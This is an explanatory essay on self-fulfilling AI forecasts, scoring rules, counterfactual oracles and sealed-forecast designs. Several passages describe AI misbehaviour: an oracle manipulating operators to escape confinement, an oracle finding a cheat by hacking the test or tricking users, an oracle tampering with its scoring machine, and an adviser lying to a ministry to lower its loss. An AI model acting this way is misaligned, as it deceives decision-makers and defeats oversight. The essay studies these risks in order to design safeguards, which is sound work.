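Luck usually makes the share s differ from the true chance, so the first term is too large on average. The second term corrects for this average excess. If the adviser gives 85% to 20 bills and 15 pass, the squared gap is 0.0100 and the correction is 0.0099, so the estimated error is almost zero. With so few bills, luck alone would produce a gap of about ten points. If 149 out of 200 bills pass, the estimate is 0.010, close to the true squared error of 0.011.

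Because the estimate is right on average, a correct forecast gets the best expected score even with only two outcomes, but individual scores are very noisy. If two bills each have a 70% chance of passing and the adviser correctly says so, its loss is 0.09 when both pass, 0.49 when both fail and −0.21 when only one passes. These losses average zero when weighted by their probabilities.

The formula is undefined for a single outcome, because n − 1 is then zero. The outcomes also have to be comparable, meaning that they have the same probability and follow the same forecast. If the forecasts are conditional, each condition needs at least two outcomes, so one vote on the AI bill or one model release isn't enough. A judge could pool votes from several legislatures, but only by assuming that their members all respond to the adviser in the same way.

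Even with plenty of outcomes, this score is the same for all fixed points. In the funding example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct once published, so each has an error of zero. Scoring only the error therefore removes the Brier score's bias towards extreme forecasts, but it gives the adviser no reason to choose one fixed point over another. An adviser could decide whether the company gets its money, for any reason or none, without affecting its own expected score. Boeken and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to the regulator example, because the regulator's response makes every published forecast wrong.

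Scoring forecasters only on calibration error can also remove the reward for distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't. Imagine 1,000 bills, half of them certain to pass and half certain to fail. One adviser gives every bill a 50% chance of passing, while another identifies each bill's fate correctly. If the judge groups the bills by forecast, both advisers have an estimated calibration error of practically zero. An ordinary Brier score would give the first adviser a loss of 0.25 and the second a loss of zero. When nobody can influence the events, a forecaster is worth consulting because of the second adviser's ability to tell them apart.

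### How a true forecast can be faulty

People usually discover that a forecaster is bad when its forecasts fail. King and Mertens (2023) argue in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* that a self-fulfilling forecast gives no such warning. Because it comes true, nobody looks for mistakes in how the forecaster made it or how others used it.

They imagine two police captains whose software predicts where crime will be high. A bug has made the predictions essentially random for both of them. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted places, where they record more crime than they otherwise would have. The other uses the predictions only to share the difficult patrols more fairly among her officers, without changing how many go to each place. After a month, the second captain notices that the predictions were useless and starts looking for the fault, while the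 first sees that they mostly came true and trusts the software more.

The same thing could happen with the AI bill. Suppose a bug makes the adviser publish a forecast of either 20% or 90% at random for each of many similar bills. Because legislators respond to what they read, 55% of the bills pass after a forecast of 20%, and 76% pass after a forecast of 90%. The adviser would seem able to tell stronger bills from weaker ones, even though its forecasts were random. A calibration check would at least show that the forecasts were too extreme, but developers who retrained the adviser on these results might correct the numbers and never find the bug.

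King and Mertens distinguish two ways a bad forecast can sustain itself. In a credibility feedback loop, apparent success makes people rely more on the forecaster, even if its methods stay the same. In an outcome feedback loop, the outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced become data for later forecasts. Retraining on published forecasts creates an outcome loop. Even without retraining, users can create a credibility loop by choosing advisers based on their records.

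The police example is a little too convenient, because the first captain's officers may have changed only how much crime the police recorded, not how much occurred. King and Mertens treat these as separate effects. A forecast is unlikely to change how a vote is recorded, but it could more easily affect how other questions about AI law are judged. For example, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether the United States would enact a law that substantively regulated AI before 1 January 2026. Its staff would settle unclear cases by asking whether the law fitted the spirit of "substantive regulation". Staff who had seen a confident forecast might interpret a borderline law in a way that matched it, though there is no evidence that this happened.

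A forecast can also prevent the event that would have tested it. King and Mertens discuss doctors who predict a poor outcome for a patient in a coma and withdraw life support for that reason. The doctors may have acted sensibly and knowingly, but the patient's death is not evidence that the prognosis was right. Similarly, if party leaders read that the AI bill has a 10% chance of passing and decide not to hold a vote, the forecast looks good even though nobody finds out how the vote would have gone.

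King and Mertens say the typical mistake is to treat something as independent of one's own actions when it isn't. An adviser that allows for the legislators' response when it publishes 70% avoids this mistake, but a legislator who takes the 70% as news about how much support the bill already had makes it. It is hard to hold anyone responsible for the result, because the adviser's developers can reply that they only predicted the vote, and the legislators can reply that they only took the prediction into account. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) argue in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* that performative systems place new responsibilities on developers and regulators, and that researchers on algorithmic fairness have paid them little attention.

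King and Mertens go further and claim that once everyone involved knows a forecast is self-fulfilling, it no longer works as a genuine prediction and is only a means of bringing about the result. This seems too strong. Legislators who want to end up on the winning side have the same reason to follow a forecast of 70% when they know it already allows for their response, because it is still a correct estimate of how likely the bill is to pass.

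### Which AI questions a forecast can reach

A good record is better evidence of foresight when the forecaster could not have affected the answers. Questions in AI forecasting surveys differ widely in this respect. In one survey, run by the website AI Digest, 421 people predicted how AI would progress in 2025, and the research organisation Epoch AI analysed the results. The table orders questions from that survey and RAND's, with an imagined case at each end, by how easily a published forecast could affect the outcome. The order is a judgement about who settles each question, since nobody has measured how each outcome responds to forecasts.

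| Question | Who settles it | Exposure to forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a benchmark that a company has run but not published | Nobody, as the score already exists | None, if the company publishes it |
| Share of Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | The public | Very low |
| Best benchmark score by the end of the year | Engineers at several companies | Low |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Their customers | Low to moderate |
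| Whether a federal AI law passes before a deadline | Congress and the president | Depends on the time left and the margin |
| OpenAI's risk ratings for its own models | A few people at OpenAI | High, if they read forecasts |
| A close vote on an AI bill | A few undecided legislators | Highest |

Benchmark forecasts provide the clearest evidence of foresight. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best score at the end of the year was 40.7%. The best score when people made their forecasts was 2%, or 24% for those who answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model. A survey advertised on social media and in a newsletter is very unlikely to have caused the improvement.

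Forecasts could influence even benchmark results. Some respondents pointed out that companies train their models to do well on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, so a prominent forecast could become a target. The median forecast was 88% and the best score was 80.9%, so if companies were aiming for the forecast, they missed it. On Cybench, which tests hacking skills, many respondents thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because these would attract scrutiny. The best reported score was 82%, against a median forecast of 62%. Still, by the same reasoning, if a question depends on what a company reports, a forecast could affect whether the company reports a score it already has.

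OpenAI's risk ratings are far more exposed to influence, because a handful of people can change them. Respondents gave median chances of 60%, 30% and 65% that OpenAI would raise its ratings for cybersecurity, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier loss of these forecasts was 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, although three questions are too few to judge by. OpenAI also controlled whether the questions could be resolved. It removed persuasion from its framework, so a fourth question, about its rating for that category, had no answer.

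A question about a law can have low exposure if the result is no longer in doubt. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's forecasters put the chance of a federal AI law at 1% with 19 days left before the question's deadline, according to *Forecasted Questions*. A published forecast could hardly have pushed a bill through Congress in that time. But a correct forecast of "no" at that point wouldn't show much skill, since nearly everyone agreed. The most informative questions are ones that forecasters disagree about and cannot affect.

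Sorting a record in this way also gives a rough check for influence. An influential adviser might do unusually well on exposed questions but no better than others on benchmarks. The 2025 survey does not show this pattern. Its median forecasts were close on several benchmarks but far too low on revenue, at $16 billion against an actual $30.4 billion. On four of the five benchmarks, between 77% and 87% of respondents' 80% ranges contained the result, compared with 58% for revenue. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data. Such differences in difficulty between exposed and unexposed questions weaken the check.

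The person who resolves the questions can also influence a forecaster's track record. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Eli, who chose the scoring method for the 2025 survey and decided how its questions resolved, committed to staying anonymous on the leaderboard. This prevented him from gaining a public reputation from his own rulings, but a forecast could still have affected his judgement of an unclear case. Questions that need little interpretation, such as those about a benchmark score, reduce this risk.

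### Advisers with different audiences

People who compare advisers' average losses usually ignore how many readers each adviser has. If two honest advisers forecast similar AI bills in separate legislatures and neither makes any error, a widely read adviser still scores better than an obscure one, because its readers make the votes more predictable.

The widely read adviser could publish any number from 51% to 100% and still have a lower expected loss than an obscure adviser who knew the exact chance. The widely read adviser would therefore seem more skilful even if it followed a crude rule, such as always saying 90%.

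Influence can also make a good adviser look worse. Imagine a bill with an 85% chance of passing if nobody reads a forecast. High forecasts alarm its opponents, who campaign harder, so 70% is the only forecast that stays correct once published. A widely read adviser that publishes 70% has an expected loss of 0.210, while an obscure adviser that publishes 85% has an expected loss of 0.1275. Ranking them by average loss would put the widely read adviser lower because people acted on its forecasts.

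Comparing advisers on the same questions is fairer. Several staff of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read *AI 2027* scenario, entered the 2025 survey under their own names. Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. They presumably had more influence than most other entrants. But if their writing had changed a benchmark score or a company's revenue, it would have changed the correct answer for every entrant, so they could not have gained simply by making the questions easier for themselves.

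Shared questions don't remove the advantage entirely, because an adviser can take its own plans into account. Suppose both advisers submit forecasts of whether the same AI bill will pass in the morning, and newspapers publish the widely read adviser's forecast that afternoon. The obscure adviser submits 55%, which would have been correct if nobody had published anything. The widely read adviser submits 70%, and its readers' reactions make that the true chance. The obscure adviser now has an expected loss of 0.2325, against 0.210 for its rival. To do as well, the obscure adviser would have had to predict what its rival was about to publish and how legislators would react.

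A judge could reduce this advantage by relying mainly on questions with little exposure, but many clients want an adviser specifically for its forecasts of laws and company decisions. To assess those forecasts, the judge would need to estimate how much each adviser's forecasts change the outcome, most directly by withholding some forecasts at random.

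## Scoring forecasts that nobody has read

A forecast can't affect a vote if no legislator sees it. An adviser scored only on hidden forecasts would again score best by forecasting honestly, but nobody could use its forecasts if they always stayed hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a design they called a counterfactual oracle, which hides a few forecasts at random, scores only those, and lets people read the rest.

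### How the counterfactual oracle works

Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted a design that would be safe even if the oracle had unlimited intelligence and at least one possible answer would lead its operators to release it from confinement. If the oracle's reward depended on what happened after the operators read its answer, it would have an incentive to find such an answer. If they never rewarded it, it would have no incentive to manipulate them, but also none to be accurate. Their procedure has five steps.

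1. The operators ask about a quantity F that they will later be able to measure, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
3. A random draw determines whether to erase the answer. The probability of an erasure, P(E), is small.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the operators switch it off. Only then do they read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true value of F, and pays the oracle a proper score S(F, o).

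The oracle's expected reward is therefore

P(E) × (the expected value of S(F, o) when an erasure happens).

The oracle can't control the random draw, so it can raise its expected score only by doing better in the erased cases. Nobody reads the answer in those cases, so it can't affect F, as a proper score requires. The best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. For a yes-or-no event, that is the event's probability. Making erasures rarer doesn't change the best answer, but it gives the oracle fewer rewards to learn from.

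*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes the draw as a biased coin that puts the system into one of two modes. In read mode, the answer can influence the world, but the reward is always zero. In reward mode, the reward depends on the world, but nobody sees the answer. The oracle can therefore never increase its reward by influencing the world. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the same idea as two parallel worlds, with the reward depending only on the one where nobody reads the answer.

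Under this design, the operators can ask only questions whose answers they could still check after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if doctors would still test the treatment after an erasure.

### An experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the predictions, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people read a company's prediction, investors and customers reacted, and its profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned only from predictions that were erased before anyone read them.

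Take the company that makes 6 when nobody reads the prediction. A prediction of 6 is exactly right after an erasure, but if people read it, the company makes

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

To stay correct after publication, a prediction x would have to satisfy x = 4.2 + 0.6x, which gives 10.5.

The network's squared error fell to zero in the erased cases but not in the published ones. Once the network has learned the unread profits, each published prediction is too low by 30% of the company's unread profit. If the operators ask about every company equally often, the average squared error of the published predictions should settle at about 19, which is equivalent to missing by more than four units.

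This experiment is better evidence of the design's drawbacks than of its safety. The network received no information about its effect on profits and had no way to search for a self-fulfilling answer, so the erasures had no manipulation to prevent.

### The sealed answer on the AI bill

Suppose the adviser's operators seal a random share of its forecasts until after the vote and score only those. The table compares the expected Brier loss of three reports on the AI bill under this rule with their expected loss when the operators score published forecasts.

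| Report | Loss if sealed | Loss if published |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.2475 | 0.237 |
| 70% | 0.2700 | 0.210 |
| 85% | 0.3375 | 0.201 |

With sealing, the adviser does best by reporting 55%, the bill's chance when nobody reads the forecast, and gains nothing by exaggerating. But it has to choose its report before it knows whether the operators will seal it, so it also reports 55% when legislators will read the forecast. The bill's chance then rises to 65.5%, so the published forecast is 10.5 percentage points too low.

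Sealing also penalises a forecast of 70%, the only one that would be correct after publication. The adviser still influences the vote, though it isn't rewarded for doing so.

### Four oracle designs compared

Armstrong later ran a simulation comparing the counterfactual oracle with three other designs. Each oracle predicts a number between −5 and 5, and the prediction affects the actual number. A prediction of about 2.5 represents a cheat, such as hacking the test or tricking a user, and is always exactly right.

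| Design | Method | Final prediction | Expected squared error if published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of its influence | Averages all past outcomes | 4 in 69% of runs, −5 in the rest | 16 or 9 |
| Low-bandwidth | Tries 11 whole numbers and keeps the best | −2 or −3 | 1 |
| High-bandwidth | Tries 101 numbers and keeps the best | 2.5 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | Averages outcomes from the tenth of rounds in which nobody sees its prediction | 1 | 2 |

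The counterfactual oracle predicts 1, which is right on average when nobody sees the prediction, but publishing it raises the average outcome to 2. The low-bandwidth oracle is more accurate once published. Armstrong designed the simulation to make the oracles behave differently, so the sizes of these errors mean little. The more useful result is that the high-bandwidth oracle, which could search freely for a good score, found the cheat. The cheat could not improve the counterfactual oracle's score, because it works by influencing readers and that oracle is scored only on predictions nobody has read.

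The low-bandwidth oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed, failed to find the cheat only because 2.5 wasn't on its list of allowed answers. It can choose only from a short list that its operators consider safe, in the extreme case yes or no. This leaves no room for a persuasive message, but the answer itself can still affect the outcome. If the adviser could report only multiples of 5%, it would still report 85% on the AI bill when scored on published forecasts.

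### Who wants the unread-world answer

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who reads a counterfactual answer is no longer in the situation it describes. People who ask a question intend to read the answer, so the assumption that nobody will read it is already false when they ask.

How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A company deciding whether to prepare for the AI bill needs the chance that it will pass, and 55% is too low. But 55% is more useful to a legislator who wants to know how much support the bill already had, because 70% includes her colleagues' reactions to the forecast.

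Warnings are the clearest case for the unread-world answer. In the earlier example, the chance of a serious AI accident was 19% if the adviser said nothing and 13% if its warning led legislators to support the bill. A government deciding whether to act needs the 19%, because that is the risk if things continue as they are. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the similar point that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that will turn out false because somebody acted on them.

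Heitzig's alternative is to publish a range. It must include the unread chance, in case people ignore the forecast, and if they act on any number in the range, the resulting chance must also fall within it. For the bill, the range starts at 55%. If legislators act on 55%, the chance becomes 65.5%, so the range must include that too, and repeating this step extends it to 70%. Because a fixed rule determines the range, the adviser can't choose an answer that suits its own ends.

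The range takes this simple form when a higher forecast never lowers the true chance and readers react to a range no more strongly than they would to some single number within it. When several forecasts would be correct, the range may leave some out. If the AI company's funding round had a 50% chance with no forecast, the honest range would be 10% to 50%. That wouldn't help investors much, and they would never learn that 90% would also have been correct.

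### Running a sealed-forecast programme

An organisation that ranks AI advisers could use sealing without building an oracle. Each adviser would submit its forecasts to a locked record. The organisation would then seal perhaps one in ten, chosen at random, until the event was over, and publish the rest. Only sealed forecasts would count towards an adviser's score, and the person deciding how each question resolved would not see them. Afterwards the organisation could release them so anyone could check the scores.

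The draw has to come after the forecast. If the adviser knew beforehand that the organisation would publish a forecast, it could report anything without affecting its score. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Paul Christiano explains that if a learning system can't predict the draw, the cases that count can't differ noticeably from those that don't. He adds that such precautions are probably excessive for most current systems.

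Parts of this already exist. Metaculus hid its professionals' forecasts from competing bots, though only to stop the bots copying them. Medicine has a closer equivalent in hold-out sets. Doctors see a model's risk scores for most patients but not for those in the hold-out set, who can still receive all the same treatments. Developers then update the model using only the hold-out patients, whose outcomes its scores did not affect. Hold-out sets are not yet standard, but *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that they are generally necessary.

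If one forecast in ten is sealed and only those are scored, an equally precise measure of the adviser's accuracy takes ten times as many questions as it would if every forecast were scored. For AI laws or major model releases, that might mean waiting decades.

### Measuring influence

Sealing also makes it possible to compare outcomes with and without publication, which a normal track record does not. Because the draw is random, sealed and published questions should be alike on average apart from publication. If 55% of bills pass when the adviser's forecasts stay sealed and 65.5% pass when it publishes them, publication probably caused the difference.

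A reliable comparison needs a lot of votes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates p₁ and p₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent questions. For 55% and 65.5%, this is about 337 in each group, or 674 altogether. If the organisation seals only one forecast in ten, it needs about 194 sealed questions and 1,750 published ones. Smaller effects are much harder to detect: if publication raised the chance from 55% to only 60%, each of two equal groups would need about 1,530 questions.

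No legislature votes on hundreds of similar AI bills, so the organisation would have to combine results from different legislatures and subjects. Votes in the same session are also unlikely to be independent, which further raises the number of bills needed. An average can also hide influence. If published forecasts help half the bills and hurt the other half by the same amount, bills with published forecasts will pass at the same rate as bills with unpublished ones.

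Even a perfect comparison measures only the effect of the forecasts that the adviser published. If the adviser had published 20% for every bill, 55% would have passed, the same as with no forecast, even though legislators were responding to every percentage point. To estimate the whole response function, the organisation would need to compare outcomes after different forecasts for similar bills. The simplest way is to publish some numbers at random, but that would mean deliberately misinforming legislators.

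### Leaks from other forecasts

Sealing one adviser's forecast doesn't stop people from reading the other advisers' forecasts. This is harmless if those forecasts would have been the same without the sealed one, because they are then part of the world the sealed adviser has to predict. It becomes a problem when advisers predict one another.

Suppose two companies each run an adviser and seal its forecasts independently. If one company seals its forecast of the AI bill, legislators can still read the other's. If they respond to it as usual, the adviser whose forecast is sealed scores best by allowing for that response. When each adviser expects its rival's forecast to be public, the only consistent pair of forecasts is 70% and 70%. If both companies seal one forecast in ten, both forecasts are about 68%.

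In the bill example, this leak makes the published forecasts more accurate. It could be serious in the funding example, where the two advisers might settle on either 10% or 90% without anyone choosing which. Hudson and Treutlein warn that a group of counterfactual oracles can end up searching for fixed points in this way even when each oracle works as intended.

The outcome is worse if both advisers run on the same model and the model allows for its copy reporting the same number. Whenever one copy's 85% is sealed, the other copy's 85% is public, so the bill's chance is 74.5%, the same as without sealing, and the best report is again 85%. One remedy, suggested by a commenter in reply to Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019), is for everyone to use the same random draw. The companies would then seal their forecasts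 of a given bill together, and the best report would return to 55%. Competing companies might not agree to this.

The same problem arises within a single organisation if the operators respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question and reading its answer, because people's reactions to that answer affect the first oracle's score. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule this out. Hudson and Treutlein expect operators to be tempted to ask again anyway, perhaps in different words. Forecasts on related questions can also leak information. If the programme publishes a forecast that party leaders will hold a vote on the AI bill, legislators may be able to infer a good deal about the sealed forecast of whether it will pass. The programme should therefore seal everything the adviser forecasts about a bill, including later updates.

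### When people miss the adviser

Once legislators rely on an adviser, a vote without its forecast may be unusual. They might postpone the vote or pay for another forecast. The sealed record would then measure how well the adviser predicts legislators who lack their usual advice. This is less of a problem if sealing is common enough that legislators are used to it.

Hudson and Treutlein suggest filling the gap with a simpler oracle that gives a fixed set of probabilities. Suppose the organisation publishes a standard 50% whenever it seals the adviser's forecast. If legislators respond to this figure as they would to the adviser's, the bill's chance is 64%, so 64% becomes the adviser's best answer. When the organisation publishes 64% for other bills, their chance is 68.2%. The forecast is then 4.2 points too low, compared with 10.5 points when legislators have nothing to read in place of a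 sealed forecast.

But legislators who know that the 50% is a placeholder may ignore it, which would return the chance to 55%. Presenting it as a real forecast would be dishonest. The organisation could reduce the error further by using the adviser's own previous forecast as the placeholder. However, Hudson and Treutlein warn against letting an oracle control its replacement, because the oracle could then influence the cases that determine its score.

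### The cost of withholding advice

Sealing does the most harm when the advice is urgent. In the accident example, withholding the adviser's warning leaves the risk at 19% instead of 13%. Sealing one such warning in ten would raise the average risk to 13.6%, which is a large increase to accept for a better scoring system.

The organisation could exempt urgent questions, but it would then have no sealed record on the questions where bad advice is most dangerous. An adviser that could recognise exempt questions would also be able to tell which of its answers wouldn't count. Hospitals face a similar choice with hold-out sets, the groups of patients whose doctors work without a predictive model's score. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) calculates the set size that minimises total cost. Too small a set makes the model worse, but a larger set means more patients whose doctors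 don't have the score. In *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues find a more general trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it.

Sealing forecasts only hypothetically would be easier, because nobody would have to withhold a real answer. In the version of the design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, erasures happen only inside the model that the system uses for planning. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues similarly suggest asking an AI how likely an event is on the assumption that its answer has no effect, for example because someone deletes it immediately.

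They acknowledge that if this assumption contradicts the AI's training data, the probability is undefined and any answer could look valid. An adviser that has published a forecast before every recent vote may have no examples of legislators voting without one. Actually sealing forecasts provides those examples, and it is the only way to check the hypothetical answers against outcomes.

### Sealed forecasts as training data

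Dai argues that, for machine learning, the counterfactual oracle amounts to supervised learning on randomly chosen cases while the system is in use. An "erasure" means choosing a forecast as a training example. The developers compare the forecast with an outcome it could not have affected, then update the model. Because this training never stops, the model can adapt as legislatures change, unlike a model trained once on old votes.

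This partly addresses the worry that an adviser might learn a goal other than the one its developers reward. An adviser that had learned to report 85% on bills like this one could not do so only in the published cases, because the draw takes place after the forecast. It would report 85% on sealed bills too, and only 55% of those would pass. The gap would exceed two standard errors after about 11 sealed votes, compared with about 70 votes if the developers had only published forecasts to score. Further training would then push the forecast back towards 55%.

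But an adviser might also try to raise its future scores by publishing a misleading forecast now that makes later sealed questions easier to predict. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle cares only about the current answer. In the discussion under Dai's post, participants broadly agree that ordinary gradient training doesn't directly reward sacrificing one score to raise later ones, while evolutionary methods can. They disagree about how likely gradient training is to produce a system that does this anyway.

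The scoring system is another weak point, because it is a physical machine that a capable enough AI might tamper with. Alex Turner raised this in reply to Dai, who thought tampering would be much less likely if the answer were stored securely and compared with the outcome by a very simple formula. Dai still considers it wrong or misleading to call the design safe without qualification. One gap is that the oracle might predict that a hostile government or AI will take control of its rewards, and start giving answers that benefit that government or AI.

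*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a broader rule that training should exclude every signal that depends on the consequences, actual or predicted, of the system's predictions. The system could still answer questions about consequences, such as whether publishing a forecast would help the AI bill pass. Sealing meets part of this requirement by keeping a published forecast's effects out of its own score. Those effects can still enter later scores, because a forecast sealed in June may concern a legislature that the adviser's published forecasts have been influencing since January.

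## Forecasting the outcome of each possible decision

Sealing protects a score by keeping forecasts from the people who need them, but a conditional forecast can stay public. The adviser gives a probability of the outcome under each decision its readers could take, without predicting which one they will take. The judge scores only the probability for the decision they took.

In the accident example, the adviser's warning changed the overall risk by changing the bill's chances, but the risk was still 30% if the bill failed and 10% if it passed. If the adviser publishes both numbers, both will be correct however legislators react. The same approach works for the regulator who steps in when a forecast exceeds 50%, because "80% if the regulator stays out, 20% if it steps in" is correct either way.

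Climate scientists already forecast this way. Boeken and colleagues give the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which predicts temperatures for several air pollution scenarios. Governments that read the predictions may cut emissions. That changes which scenario happens, but not how much warming each would bring.

### Other routes to the outcome

Boeken and colleagues prove that, if we know only which things can influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if the forecast can affect the outcome solely through the decision. In that case, the chance of the outcome given the decision is the same whatever the adviser publishes, and it is the only correct forecast. If the forecast can affect the outcome in any other way, they can construct a response to it that makes every conditional forecast wrong.

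Conditioning a forecast on the result of a vote removes the effect of legislators' reactions, but AI policy forecasts can still change their own outcomes in many other ways. AI companies might read "30% if the bill fails" and tighten their own precautions, so that the risk without the bill falls below 30%. The problem is worse for forecasts of investment. Suppose the adviser forecasts whether private investment in AI will grow in the year after a vote on a licensing bill, with one probability for each result, and investors read the forecast. Let the true chance of growth if the bill passes be 0.28 + 0.3p, where p is the adviser's forecast for that case, and ignore any effect on the vote. The only correct forecast is 40%, but the adviser gets the best expected Brier score by reporting 32.5%, which makes the true chance about 37.8%.

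As this example shows, a correct forecast can still exist when there is a second route. But a second route means that there may be no correct forecast, or more than one.

Sometimes the adviser can block the extra route by adding conditions. An adviser asked whether a company will release a certain model could give four forecasts, one for each combination of the bill passing or failing and investment growing or not. Each further yes-or-no condition doubles the number of forecasts, and only one of them can be checked against what happens. Adding conditions also can't help when the forecast is about investment itself. Boeken and colleagues concede that their condition may be hard to justify in practice.

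Secrecy can also stop a forecast from changing its own outcome through the people who would otherwise react to it. For example, a company's board can read a forecast without showing it to investors. This is mostly not possible for a legislature, because it debates in public.

### What follows a decision and what it causes

"The chance of an accident if the bill passes" can mean how often accidents happen in places that pass such bills, or how likely an accident would be if this legislature passed this bill. The two can support opposite conclusions about the bill. Suppose legislatures face dangerous and calm times equally often, but are much more likely to pass the bill in dangerous times. Accidents could then be more common where the bill passes, even if passing it reduces the risk.

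| | Dangerous times | Calm times | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident risk without the bill | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Accident risk with the bill | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| Share of legislatures that pass it | 90% | 10% | 50% |

The bill cuts the risk in both situations, and on average from 30% to 10%. But nine out of ten legislatures that pass it are in dangerous times, so accidents follow in

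0.9 × 18% + 0.1 × 2% = 16.4%

of the cases where the bill passes. Where it fails, the figure is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 10% = 14%. An adviser scored on what happens after each decision should report 16.4% with the bill and 14% without it. Both forecasts would be accurate. A legislator who took them for the bill's effects would vote against a law that cuts the risk by two thirds.

These forecasts would also become inaccurate if they changed legislators' minds, because they would then change which legislatures passed the bill. Suppose that, after reading them, legislatures voted without regard to the danger. Accidents would then follow 10% of passed bills and 30% of failed ones, even though the bill worked as before. So the forecast can affect its own accuracy even when it affects accidents only through the vote. The guarantee therefore also requires that no hidden factor affects both the decision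 and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues make this assumption when they consider a decision-maker who acts on the forecast.

The adviser could give separate forecasts for dangerous and calm times if it can tell them apart. But legislators often have private briefings and other information that the adviser lacks, and any of it could link their votes to the outcome. A ministry that based its choice only on the forecasts would avoid this problem, but the adviser would then have a reason to lie in order to influence the choice.

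### A lie that nobody tests

A ministry has to choose between two rules for AI companies. A rule succeeds if serious incidents fall within two years, and the ministry will adopt whichever rule has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chance is 50% for rule A and 25% for rule B. No forecast can change either number, and there are no hidden factors.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Rule adopted | Expected Brier loss |
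|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | A | 0.25 |
| 20% | 25% | B | 0.19 |

If the adviser forecasts honestly, the ministry adopts rule A, the better rule. But rule A is as likely to fail as to succeed, so the adviser gets the largest loss a correct forecast can have. If the adviser instead reports a 20% chance of success for rule A, the ministry adopts rule B. The forecast for B is correct, and the adviser's loss is smaller because B's failure is easier to predict than A's outcome. The adviser is not penalized for the lie about A because nobody ever finds out how A would have done.

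This adviser would pass a calibration check, because about 25% of the rules that ministries adopted after a forecast of 25% would succeed. But the ministries would succeed half as often as they could have.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified this incentive in 2010, and Boeken and colleagues adapted the example from their work. Othman and Sandholm also proved that if the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule can make reporting honestly on every option the adviser's only best strategy. Suppose two advisers agree about rule B but disagree about rule A. If the ministry adopts B, both expect the same score from any given report, so no scoring rule can give each of them a reason to report its own view of A.

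Markets have the same problem. Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999. Traders would forecast the result of each option, the decision-maker would choose, and the organisers would cancel all bets on the options not taken. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market forecast is a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and a 40% chance for wind. The last trader agrees with the forecast for wind but knows that solar's real chance is only one third. If she says so, the company picks wind, and she earns nothing because she has not improved the forecast for wind. If she also claims that wind is hopeless, the company picks solar, which she knows is the worse investment, and pays her for correcting the solar forecast.

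In these cases the adviser at least forecasts the chosen option honestly. Under other decision procedures, the adviser can gain by misreporting that forecast too. Suppose the ministry prefers rule B because it is cheap to enforce, and will adopt it if its forecast chance of success is at least 40%. Honest forecasts again lead to rule A and a loss of 0.25. If the adviser reports 40% for B, the ministry adopts B, which has a 25% chance, and the loss is 0.21. The adviser gains from a wrong forecast even though it is scored against what happens. Boeken calculates the same loss for a similar misreport. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scores can reward such misreports whenever some outcomes are easier to forecast than others and nothing restricts how the decision depends on the forecast.

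### Choosing at random

The lie about rule A succeeds because nobody tests it. If the ministry sometimes adopted the rule with the worse forecast, it would test some of these lies. Suppose it chooses at random, with a 95% chance of following the forecasts and a 5% chance of adopting the other rule.

That isn't enough by itself, because the adviser still expects to lose less by lying (0.195 against 0.247) when the ministry tests the lie so rarely. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) divides each score by the probability that the decision-maker had assigned to the option it took. Under this rule, the ministry multiplies the adviser's loss by 20 when it adopts the 5% option and by about 1.05 when it adopts the 95% option.

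| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Ordinary expected loss | Reweighted expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.247 | 0.438 |
| 20% | 25% | 0.195 | 0.528 |

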